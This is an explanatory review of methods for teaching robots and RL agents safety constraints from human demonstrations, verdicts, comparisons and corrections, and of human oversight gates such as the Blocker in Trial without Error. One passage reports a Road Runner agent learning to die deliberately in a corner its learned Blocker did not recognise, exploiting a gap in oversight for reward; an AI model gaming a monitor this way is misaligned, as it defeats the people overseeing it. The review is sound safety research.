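Both demonstrations are safe, so 2φ₁ ≤ ξ and 2φ₂ ≤ ξ. Adding these and dividing by two gives φ₁ + φ₂ ≤ ξ, which is the constraint for (1, 1). A policy that averages one door and one box is therefore safe whatever the weights are, so the robot doesn't need a trial to check it. For example, if a door has weight 3, a box has weight 1 and the limit is 6, the demonstrations total 6 and 2, and the mixture totals 4.

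The same argument works for any number of constraints and demonstrations. If f(π) stands for the feature totals of policy π, and the demonstrated policies are π₁ to πₖ, the safe set is

S = { π : f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and all λᵢ adding up to 1 }

Geometrically, S is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The agent can then search S for the policy with the highest reward for its own task. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in S is safe, and that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

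The set can be much smaller than the owner intended. With only the two demonstrations above, the set is the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). CoCoRL doesn't assume that less is always safer, so the set excludes (0.5, 0.5) even though it includes (1, 1), which opens more doors and moves more boxes. A third demonstration, in which the robot stands still, extends the set to a triangle. If the owner would accept up to two doors and two boxes in the same run, her safe set is a square with twice the triangle's area. For a task that earns one point per door and one per box, the best policy in the triangle earns 2 points and the best safe policy earns 4.

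The averages can also hide a violation. Suppose the owner accepts open doors or moved boxes, but never both in one run. Choosing one of the two demonstrated policies at random respects her rule and averages (1, 1). A policy that always opens one door and moves one box has the same averages but breaks the rule in every run. To distinguish the two, the robot would need another feature that records when both happen in the same run.

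Finally, the robot must know which feature totals a new policy will produce. It knows this if it only alternates between demonstrated policies. For any other policy, it needs an accurate model or trials, and a trial could be unsafe.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

If rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the best safe policy for any reward lies at a corner of the true safe set. Each demonstrator who makes the best safe choice therefore reveals one corner, and demonstrators with different aims reveal different corners. The square above has four corners, so four well-chosen demonstrations would be enough.

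If the demonstrators' aims are random, some corners may take a long time to appear. Lindner and colleagues prove that the agent loses no reward on a new task from the same distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

k ≥ log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

demonstrations, where v is the largest possible number of corners. With v = 4 and δ = 0.1, this is 146. The number of corners can grow as n^(d/2) for n constraints and d features. Ten constraints on ten features could have on the order of 100,000 corners, which raises the bound to about 14 million.

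The theorem treats each "demonstration" as a policy with known averages, but in practice the agent has to estimate those averages from recorded runs. The paper gives a bound for this too. In the square example, there are four constraints and 146 demonstrators, and if γ is 0.9, total costs can reach 10. To be 90% confident of exceeding the limits by at most 1, the agent would need 87 runs from each demonstrator, or about 12,700 in total.

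The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a simulated driving task where a car had to turn left, turn right or go straight at a junction, CoCoRL earned high rewards after about 200. Lindner and colleagues also tested it on going straight after training it only on left and right turns, and on a road with aggressive drivers after training it on one with defensive drivers. It produced safe controllers in every setting. When the search for a controller in S failed, the car stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

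CoCoRL was compared with inverse reinforcement learning, which explains demonstrations with a reward alone. The controllers from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars, and they did worse when the task changed. Part of the problem is that a reward alone cannot always enforce a limit on an average. In the carpet example with an average limit of 0.25, the best policy crosses in a quarter of its runs. A reward that makes this mixture optimal must give crossing and the detour equal value, so crossing every time is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

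Another comparison method chose the best of the demonstrated policies and copied it. It earned more than CoCoRL on the original driving task because its copies were perfect by design. It did much worse at going straight, a task nobody had demonstrated, and became unsafe when the other drivers changed.

### Requesting the right demonstration

Many demonstrations repeat what the robot already knows. If the owner walks straight across a room, she reveals nothing about the rug in the corner. She reveals more if her path bends around the rug, and most if it bends around an edge the robot is unsure about.

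*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method for choosing where the next demonstration should start and end. The method assumes that the demonstrator takes a path that small changes can't shorten without breaking a constraint. Where the path bends for no other known reason, it must be touching the boundary of a forbidden area. The method calculates these points of contact and the direction the boundary faces there, then uses a Gaussian process to draw several boundaries that fit them.

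For each possible boundary, the method finds the point of greatest uncertainty. It then looks for a start and a goal such that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary at that point. The right start and goal depend on whether the boundary bulges outwards or curves inwards, which is unknown, so the method requests a demonstration for each case.

The table shows how much of the space the method correctly classified as safe or unsafe in simulation, compared with random requests.

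| Demonstrator | Chosen requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 1 | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 2 | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, obstacle 3 | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, random requests left about seven times as many errors as the method did. Most errors were near the boundaries, where a robot looking for the shortest path is likely to go. The method also did better with a real seven-jointed robot arm, although Qiu and colleagues give no percentages for the arm.

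An optimisation program produced the new demonstrations, so the results don't show how well a person would follow such requests. A person might also find some requests unacceptable. Depending on the type of request, the start and goal points had to have an estimated probability of at least 55% of being safe, or only 30% for some start points. A person could refuse to start in a forbidden place, and the refusal would be informative, but the method doesn't use refusals.

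### Exploring what the demonstrations leave open

To tell whether an action the expert avoids would have earned more reward, the agent has to know where the action leads. Yue and colleagues propose two strategies for an agent that must learn this by exploring.

BEAR sends the agent wherever its estimates of the costs are least certain. For each combination of state and action, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N visits. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is at most proportional to

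σ² × S × A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor σ is large when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's choice. Halving the smallest such difference roughly quadruples the bound, much as options close to the limit were the hardest to judge in Adaptive Constraint Learning. Looking further ahead is even more expensive. Because σ also depends on γ, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the bound by about 64.

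BEAR uses samples on places that no sensible policy would visit. The second strategy, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal under the current estimates. Its bound is never higher than BEAR's, and it is lower when the forbidden actions are clearly more costly than the allowed ones. In four simulated grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies tested. In two of the grids it did not recover all the true constraints, because some did not affect the expert's best route.

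Neither strategy avoids human effort or violations altogether. In every state the agent visits, it also observes what the expert would do there, so each sample includes a small demonstration. This took no human effort in the experiments because the expert was a computer program. The theorems limit the number of samples but not violations, and the agent may enter a forbidden area while it is still learning where the area is.

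### What demonstrations cost

None of these experiments measured the effort of human demonstrators. CoCoRL's driving demonstrations were synthetic too. The apple experiment gives a better idea of the burden, since recording runs took most of the human effort. A demonstrator also has to be able to do the task. An owner can easily walk to a light switch, but few people can fly a quadcopter through a narrow gap to show where it may go.

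People's mistakes affect the methods in different ways.

| Demonstration | CoCoRL | Inverse constrained reinforcement learning with a known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe but needlessly roundabout | Still safe, but may miss better policies | May treat a harmless shortcut as forbidden |
| Breaks a constraint | May treat unsafe policies as safe | May treat the violation as allowed |

For example, suppose the true limit is two doors, and a careless demonstrator averages four. If CoCoRL also has the demonstration of standing still, it will classify three doors as safe. An owner who walks around the carpet out of habit causes the opposite error in a method that assumes she wanted the shortest route, because it will infer that the carpet is banned. CoCoRL infers nothing from her detour.

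Too much caution is easier to repair than too little, because the agent still has a safe policy to improve on. Wendl and colleagues mention that SOOPER's starting policy can be learned from demonstrations, so the robot could begin inside CoCoRL's safe set and gradually move beyond it. But SOOPER needs a cost for each new thing it tries, and the demonstrations don't provide one for behaviour outside that set. If only the owner knows which behaviour she objects to, she will have to judge the new behaviour herself.

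## What can be learned from verdicts on whole runs, comparisons and corrections?

Each of SABRE's yes/no labels covers one action in one situation, so judging a new 100-step run could need 100 labels. An owner who doesn't want to label every step could instead watch the run and give a single verdict, pick the better of two runs, or nudge the robot while it moves. These answers take less effort, but the robot has to infer more from them.

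### One verdict for a hundred steps

If the owner calls a 100-step run safe, she confirms that all 100 steps were safe. If she calls it unsafe, at least one step was unsafe, but the robot doesn't know which steps or how many.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, turn such verdicts into a cost for each step. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), assumes that every step is either safe or unsafe and that the person calls a run unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a is safe in state s, then

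P(run is safe) = p(s₁, a₁) × p(s₂, a₂) × … × p(s₁₀₀, a₁₀₀)

RLSF copies the verdict on a run to each of its steps and trains a neural network on the steps separately. Training the network to match the product of the step probabilities to the verdict would be unstable, because a product of 100 probabilities is usually close to zero. For example, an untrained network that gives every step a probability of 0.5 gives the whole run about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

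Many of the copied labels are wrong, but only in one direction. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe run, so its label is always "unsafe". A safe step gets the label "safe" in some runs and "unsafe" in others. The best estimate is then

p(s, a) = (times the step occurs in safe runs) / (times it occurs in any labelled run)

RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot makes a certain turn in the hallway in 30 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. The estimate is 0.6, so the turn gets a cost of 0. The strip of floor beside the carpet appears in 5 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones, because a robot that goes there usually carries on across the carpet. The estimate is 0.2, so the strip gets a cost of 1 although it is harmless.

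RLSF can therefore overestimate costs but not underestimate them, provided the verdicts are correct and cover every combination of state and action. A policy that keeps the learned costs within the limit then keeps the true costs within it too. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the costs of combinations missing from the data, and it can overestimate or underestimate them. Overestimates tend to last longer because the agent avoids the states concerned and so never collects the safe runs that would correct the error. If it underestimates a state's cost, it visits that state and receives a verdict, but violates the constraint in the process.

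The person can reduce the overestimation by judging shorter segments of each run, but only single-step labels are guaranteed to remove it.

### Showing only unfamiliar runs

RLSF saves effort by requesting verdicts only on runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. It gives every state a short binary code, which similar states usually share, and checks which codes have already appeared in labelled runs. Requests become rarer as the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent. In one test, RLSF used about 1,950 verdicts on average and worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing those with the most uncertain predictions, even though the other methods had 2,000 verdicts each.

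The table covers six simulated tasks. It compares RLSF, which received one verdict for each run of 500 or 1,000 steps, with a standard agent that knew the true cost.

| Task | Verdicts | Reward: RLSF | Reward: true cost known | Steps in violation: RLSF | Steps in violation: true cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, simple robot | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Circle, car | 1,063 | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% |
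| Swimmer | 647 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% | 3.91% |
| Half-cheetah | 4,113 | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,409 | 1,705 | 0.29% | 0.19% |
| Walker | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% |

The comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage because its figures are averages over six repetitions, while the other agent's figures come from its best repetition.

In harder tasks, Chirra and colleagues went back to single-step labels. Some tasks had small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly, so one verdict on 1,000 steps gave little information about where the contact happened. In the driving tasks, the untrained car was so dangerous that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, so verdicts on whole segments would have given almost no information. One obstacle task took 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or about 7.9 million labels. The driving tasks took between about 290,000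 and 620,000 labels. A script supplied all of these labels, and no person could have given that many.

Costs learned with one robot can be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues used the costs learned with the simple robot in the circle task to train a four-legged robot, without new feedback. It broke the limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a four-legged robot trained on the true cost, but earned about a quarter less reward than that robot.

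All these percentages describe agents after training. RLSF does not limit violations while it learns, and it needs some unsafe runs for the person to object to, so it should be trained in a simulator.

### A ranking has no zero point

People often find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to judge either one alone. The usual model of such answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two runs have total costs C₁ and C₂, it assumes that

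P(person prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

Adding 5 to both costs doesn't change which option the owner prefers. An owner who prefers the detour to the carpet may accept both, only the detour, or neither, and further comparisons between the two won't show which.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore also collects a safe/unsafe label for each run. The method treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit and has a cost of 0. Safe runs should have learned costs below 0, and unsafe runs should have learned costs above 0.

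Ranking the runs correctly and putting each on the right side of the limit still isn't enough when the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 10, nine runs out of ten cost 5, and the tenth costs 100. The average is 14.5, so the policy is unsafe. Measured from the limit, the true costs are −5 for nine runs and +90 for the tenth. A model that learns −5 and +20 gets the order and the sides right, but its average is −2.5, so the agent classes the policy as safe. Li and colleagues argue that this error is common. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to get into more trouble, so a few runs are extremely costly, whereas the standard model tends to learn a symmetrical spread of costs.

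Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), adds a "dead zone" above the limit. Training pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above δ, not just above 0. They prove that the dead zone raises the learned costs of unsafe runs, but not that the average learned cost matches the true average, so the result depends on δ. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, δ = 1 led to an actual cost of 18.5, while δ = 2 made the agent too cautious.

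To reduce the work during training, people label most runs in advance, from stored data. They then label small batches of new runs as the policy changes, and PbCRL adjusts δ if it predicts too many or too few unsafe runs. Without the new labels, the agent in the same task ended with a cost of 22.7, above the limit.

The next table gives the reward and then the actual cost for three navigation tasks.

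| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Standard comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

The standard comparison model also had safe/unsafe labels, but it exceeded the limit in all three tasks. RLSF stayed far below the limit but made little progress on the tasks. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that judging segments leads to overestimation. Chirra and colleagues had used single-step labels in a similar goal task with a looser limit, where RLSF earned 94% of the reward of the agent that knew the true cost. PbCRL makes the strong assumption that people never make mistakes or contradict themselves.

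### When people also want other things

So far the comparisons have been about safety alone. If a robot asks a family which of two runs is better, one person may favour the faster run and another the quieter one, although both want the robot to stay away from the stairs. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study whether an agent can recover the preferences that everyone shares.

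They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. Suppose the personal part is between −1 and 1 per step and a run has 50 steps. The personal parts of two runs can then differ by at most 100 in total. If K is above 100, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will also learn to rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

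Such a model also learns what most people happen to want. Suppose there are n possible runs and that, whenever people disagree about two of them, the largest group ranks at least N others in between. Lin and Brown prove that the model copies this group's ranking exactly once the group supplies more than

(n − 1) / (N + n)

of the comparisons. With 100 runs and N = 20, the threshold is 99/120, or 82.5%. If the robot then gets a new task and adds the learned reward to the new one, it will still be drawn towards the largest group's old goal.

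Lin and Brown's alternative combines behaviours instead of rewards. One neural network sorts the comparisons by what each person seems to want, and the agent learns a separate skill for each of these aims. For a new task, a second policy chooses a skill at each step, based only on the new reward. Every skill avoids unsafe steps, so a mixture of skills should avoid them too. This is certain only if each skill is optimal; otherwise, the bound on violations grows as the skills get worse.

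Lin and Brown tested two versions in six simulated environments. The table scales the results so that an agent with access to the true safety penalty has a reward of 1 and an agent that ignored safety has a violation score of 1.

| Source of safety information | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Mixed comparisons, added to the new reward with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
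| Mixed comparisons, turned into skills | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Asking about safety separately gave the best result, so the skills are most useful when someone has already collected mixed comparisons. When one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, average reward and violations changed by less than 0.02 with the skills, while adding the rewards together made the results at least 0.1 worse. Random errors in the answers increased violations but hardly affected the reward.

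Simulated users made the comparisons, and half of the agents that produced the recorded runs had learned to ignore safety, so many violations took place before the method started. The method also assumes that each step can be judged safe or unsafe on its own. It would fail to enforce a rule against opening doors and moving boxes in the same run, because the robot could break the rule by switching between two skills that are each acceptable. CoCoRL's averages could also miss this rule.

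In a small language test, the agent chose between two answers to a single question. Some answers were harmful, and one of the two users supplied 80% of the comparisons. The skill-based agent avoided all harmful answers and scored 0.75 on its new task. An agent trained on the task alone scored 0.95 but had an average harm score of 0.24.

### Staying inside the limit during training

None of these methods prevents violations while the agent is learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the agent runs to satisfy the constraints, including those it runs only to collect feedback.

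Their method asks people for comparisons, in which they choose the more helpful or the less harmful of two runs, and for absolute judgements, in which they decide whether one run is acceptable. Several people answer each question, and the method converts the share who give each answer into a number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) of people say yes to a run with a safety margin of x. The run is therefore exactly at the limit if half say yes, and has a margin of about 1 if 73% do. This conversion works only if the relationship between margin and disagreement is known. If everyone says yes, the run is probably well inside the limit, but the answers don't show how far.

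The agent then maximises

expected reward + η × (sum of the logarithms of the safety margins)

The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. When the agent updates its policy, it weights each constraint by η divided by that constraint's margin. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

Each update has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy, people give absolute judgements, and the method calculates a cautious estimate of each margin.
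2. The agent makes small random changes to the policy's parameters and runs each changed policy. People compare the result with a run of the current policy. This shows which changes help, without a formula for the reward, and is what "zeroth-order" refers to. Both runs use the same random numbers, so they differ only once the two policies choose different actions.
3. The agent changes its policy in the most promising direction, but never far enough to use up more than half of any margin.

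Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the current policy and all the changed versions of it stay within the limits throughout training. The proof assumes that the agent starts from a policy with a known safety margin and that, near the limits, some change always improves every nearly broken constraint at once. The limits apply to a policy's average behaviour, not to each answer.

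Leaving out constants and logarithms, the amounts needed to get within about ε of the best safe policy are at most

runs: ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵

human answers: ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷

where d is the number of parameters in the policy. The first exponent comes from about ε⁻² updates with ε⁻⁴ runs each. So many runs are needed because a small error in a margin has a large effect near the limit, and the method has to measure margins to within about ε². Each run then needs about ε⁻² people to judge it, which gives ε⁻⁸ answers. Halving ε multiplies the first term for runs by 64 and the first term for answers by 256.

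An agent that observes rewards and costs directly also needs about ε⁻⁶ runs, so Chen and colleagues attribute the extra factor of ε⁻² to human feedback. They also point out that the leading terms don't depend on d. This helps only if ε is extremely small, because the second term for answers is larger than the leading term until ε falls below about 1/d⁵. That threshold is 1/32,768 for a policy with eight parameters and 10⁻¹⁵ for one with 1,000.

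The first experiment used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. No policy broke a constraint in any of ten repetitions of 2,000 updates each. An earlier method that corrects violations after they happen broke a constraint in about two thirds of its updates, though it came closer to the best reward. With the more accurate feedback setting, one repetition used about 1.3 billion simulated answers, calculated from the paper's settings.

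In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, to be more helpful without becoming more harmful. They adjusted only eight parameters. Two other models scored each response, and 256 simulated people gave random answers based on those scores.

| Method | Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | Lowest safety margin | Updates that broke the limit |
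|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 2.74 | +0.025 | None |
| Earlier method | 2.94 | −0.51 | 43.5% |

Avoiding violations therefore meant giving up a little over a third of the possible improvement in helpfulness. It also took about 157 million simulated answers over 300 updates. The simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the margins would stay positive with real people, whose disagreements may follow another pattern.

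### "More to the left"

A robot can learn much more from a correction than from a comparison if it can work out what would make the correction sensible. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots that use model predictive control. The robot knows its task and how it moves, but not the safety constraint. The user only has to indicate a direction, such as "left", not how far to go.

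Suppose a robot drives past a shelf on its right and estimates that it must keep at least 30 cm away. It adds a 5 cm margin and plans to pass at 35 cm. If 30 cm were right, this would be the best compromise between speed and safety, so if the owner says "left", she must want more than 30 cm. The method also assumes that people correct a robot before it crosses their limit, so 35 cm must still be acceptable. Her limit is therefore between 30 and 35 cm.

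With several unknowns, the constraint is a weighted sum of r known features, and the robot starts with a box that contains all the weights it considers possible. Each correction removes the part of the box in which that correction would make the plan worse. The cut always passes through the robot's current guess. If the guess is near an edge, the cut may remove only a sliver, so the robot guesses near the middle, at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining region. Xie and colleagues prove that each correction then removes at least 1/r of what is left. The robot finds acceptable weights after at most

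K = ln(v / V) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up, where V is the volume of the starting box and v is the volume of a small ball of weights that the user would accept.

In a simulated pendulum task with two unknown weights, V was 64 and the ball had a radius of 0.02, so the formula gives 16 corrections. (The paper gives 17.28, but its calculation leaves out a factor of π.) The method needed 11.8 corrections on average. A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240, because it treated the size as exact. For a robot arm with five unknown weights, the formula gives 69, and the first method needed 25 to 30.

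The method can often detect when the right weights are outside the box. Its guesses then move towards the edge of the box, and it reports a failure. In one pendulum test, this happened after seven corrections. SABRE has no such check for when the true rule is missing from its candidates.

Xie and colleagues also tested the method with people. In two computer games, participants used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a narrow slot. The participants could see the openings, but the robots had no information about their locations. Users also taught a real robot arm to pour water while moving. Xie and colleagues report that tens of corrections were enough to teach the constraints.

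This is far fewer than the millions of answers in the language-model experiment, but the robots started with much more information. They had a model of their own movement, an exact description of the task and a short list of features that could express the constraint. The user also had to watch the robot and correct it before it went too far. If she reacted too late, she could press an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe place. The method doesn't learn from these stops, and the bound on corrections doesn't limit their number.

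## When should a person watching the agent step in?

A robot can also learn from an emergency stop if it records what it was about to do when the owner pressed the button. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Trial without Error* to try to train agents without a single violation. A person watches the agent and blocks any dangerous action before it happens. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions and then takes over from the person.

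### Watching three Atari games

The agents learned to play three Atari games. Losing these games does no real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
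| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | More than 10,000, or 50 per 10,000 frames | 1 per 10,000 frames |

The training had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. At each step the agent proposed an action. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the researcher blocked it and the agent received a penalty.
2. The game paused while the Blocker trained on the recorded decisions.
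3. The Blocker then oversaw the agent for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold blocks many harmless actions, which may leave the agent unable to learn the game, while a high threshold lets some catastrophes through. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn.

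Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but free to cause them never stopped causing them. In Pong, this seems to happen because an agent that has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen rarely receives the penalty, so further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

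Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of level 1, where it scored more points than on level 2. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't recognise the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

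The researchers looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. This reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

In Pong, the Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But Pong's forbidden zone is easy to recognise, and in all three games the person could prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. This isn't always possible. A Pong player who loses a point, for example, may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

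### Why a careful agent takes longer to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours.

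The total was this low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

Dangers that are hard to reach cause the same problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year, so Saunders and colleagues conclude that their implementation would not scale to such games. They suggest several ways to reduce the work. For example, the agent could seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, and the person could take breaks when the agent is in familiar territory or far from danger.

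### Who decides on the takeover

A person can take breaks only if something else decides when she is needed. The rule that decides when control passes to her is called a gate. In HG-DAgger, an imitation-learning method from 2019, the person herself is the gate. She watches the robot and takes over when she sees fit, and the robot learns to copy what she does.

This can work well if training is short. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a delivery robot to drive along a corridor with about seven minutes of supervision. Unlike HG-DAgger, which learns only from the person's actions, their method also learns from the robot's actions that she interrupted. In 20 trials of each skill, the robot got past static obstacles 85% of the time and moving people 90% of the time, and it always stopped when someone suddenly stepped in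 front of it. A robot that copied a similar number of recorded human actions succeeded in 50%, 45% and 60% of trials, respectively.

Constant attention is a small burden for seven minutes but not for a year. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, moves the decision to the robot, which calls for help when a situation looks new or risky and tries to stay within a budget of requests. A gate of this kind could work as follows:

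1. Before each action, the robot calculates a novelty score and a risk score. Novelty could be the amount of disagreement among several copies of its policy, and risk could be the estimated probability that the run will fail.
2. If either score is above its threshold, the robot stops and calls the person.
3. The person takes over, and the robot adds her actions to its training data.
4. The robot resumes control when both scores have fallen well below their thresholds. The gap prevents control from switching back and forth at every step.
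5. After each run, the robot adjusts the thresholds to its budget. If it may call in 2% of situations, it sets them so that about 2% of recent situations would have triggered a call.

Suppose a robot meets 10,000 situations, of which 20 are dangerous, and combines novelty and risk into a single score from 0 to 1. The results could look like this:

| Threshold | Dangers missed | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|
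| 0.2 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 20 |

A budget of calls limits the person's work but not the number of violations. With a budget of 200 calls, the robot would choose a threshold of 0.5 and miss two dangers. If it then moved to a workshop where 400 of the 10,000 situations were dangerous, 200 calls could not cover them all, however good the scores were.

Saunders and colleagues set a stricter requirement for avoiding every catastrophe. Whenever a new kind of catastrophe is possible, the robot must either block the action itself or make sure a person is watching. A robot that can safely stand still can wait for an answer, but a car in traffic may not have time. There are also theoretical limits on how rarely an agent can ask.

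A novelty score might have detected the trick in Road Runner, since the top of the screen looked different from the rest of the game. It would not help with a danger that looks familiar, such as when a box the robot has pushed many times now contains a vase.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

People also take over when a robot is stuck but in no danger. For example, a robot arm may press a plug against the edge of a socket for a minute without harming anything or making progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) handles these cases with a gate that passes control to an automatic recovery policy when progress stalls, so the operator has to step in less often.

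The gate relies on an estimate V of how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. The model behind this estimate learns from recorded runs, in which progress rises evenly from 0 to 1 if the run succeeded and stays at 0 if it failed. The gate then compares recent progress with an expected rate ε:

R = (1 − V) × Σᵢ γᵢ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in V at each recent step, and the weights γᵢ are smaller for older steps. If ε is 0.02, V is 0.3, and all the weights are 1, then one stalled step gives R = 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 when the other steps progress at the expected rate. Five stalled steps give 0.07. At V = 0.9, the same five steps give only 0.01, because the gate tolerates more stalling near the end of the task.

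When a score based on R reaches a threshold, the robot searches its memory of past interventions for a similar situation. It finds a better state that the earlier run later reached, and the recovery policy steers towards it.

Deng and colleagues tested the gate on a real robot arm with five tasks: picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They added the gate to HIL-SERL, a 2025 method in which an operator corrects the robot while it learns. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) later tested a successor on a partly different set of five tasks. The table shows the averages from both studies.

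| Study | Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| UniIntervene++ | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| | AutoSERL (recovery based on one demonstration) | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

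In the first study, each method had 20 test runs on each of five tasks, so the difference between 81% and 88% is seven runs out of 100 and could be due to chance. The reduction in human control is much larger and appeared in every task.

Intervention rates also depend on the operator and the setup. When HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard, people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in another, although both used the same type of robot arm. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing methods within a study than across studies.

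UniIntervene's gate doesn't change during training, although the robot needs less help as it improves. UniIntervene++ instead learns which of three controllers to use: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back towards a demonstrated path, or a program of movements for the task. It applies a small penalty for using either kind of help. It also withholds help at regular intervals to test the robot's own policy, and lengthens these tests when the policy keeps passing.

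In the ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Averaged over all tasks and all of training, some form of help controlled 56% of the steps, but hardly any of that help came from a person. The person's 0.8% share doesn't include the work of preparing the demonstrations and the program. The researchers tried leaving out the program in two tasks, and the robot never learned either one.

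### Is stalling the main cost?

Deng and colleagues conclude that the main problem with this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Their best evidence is that a gate designed to detect stalled progress cut human control by more than half. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They report that once automatic controllers handled routine corrections, the remaining takeovers were mainly safety overrides early in training and took up less than 1% of the steps.

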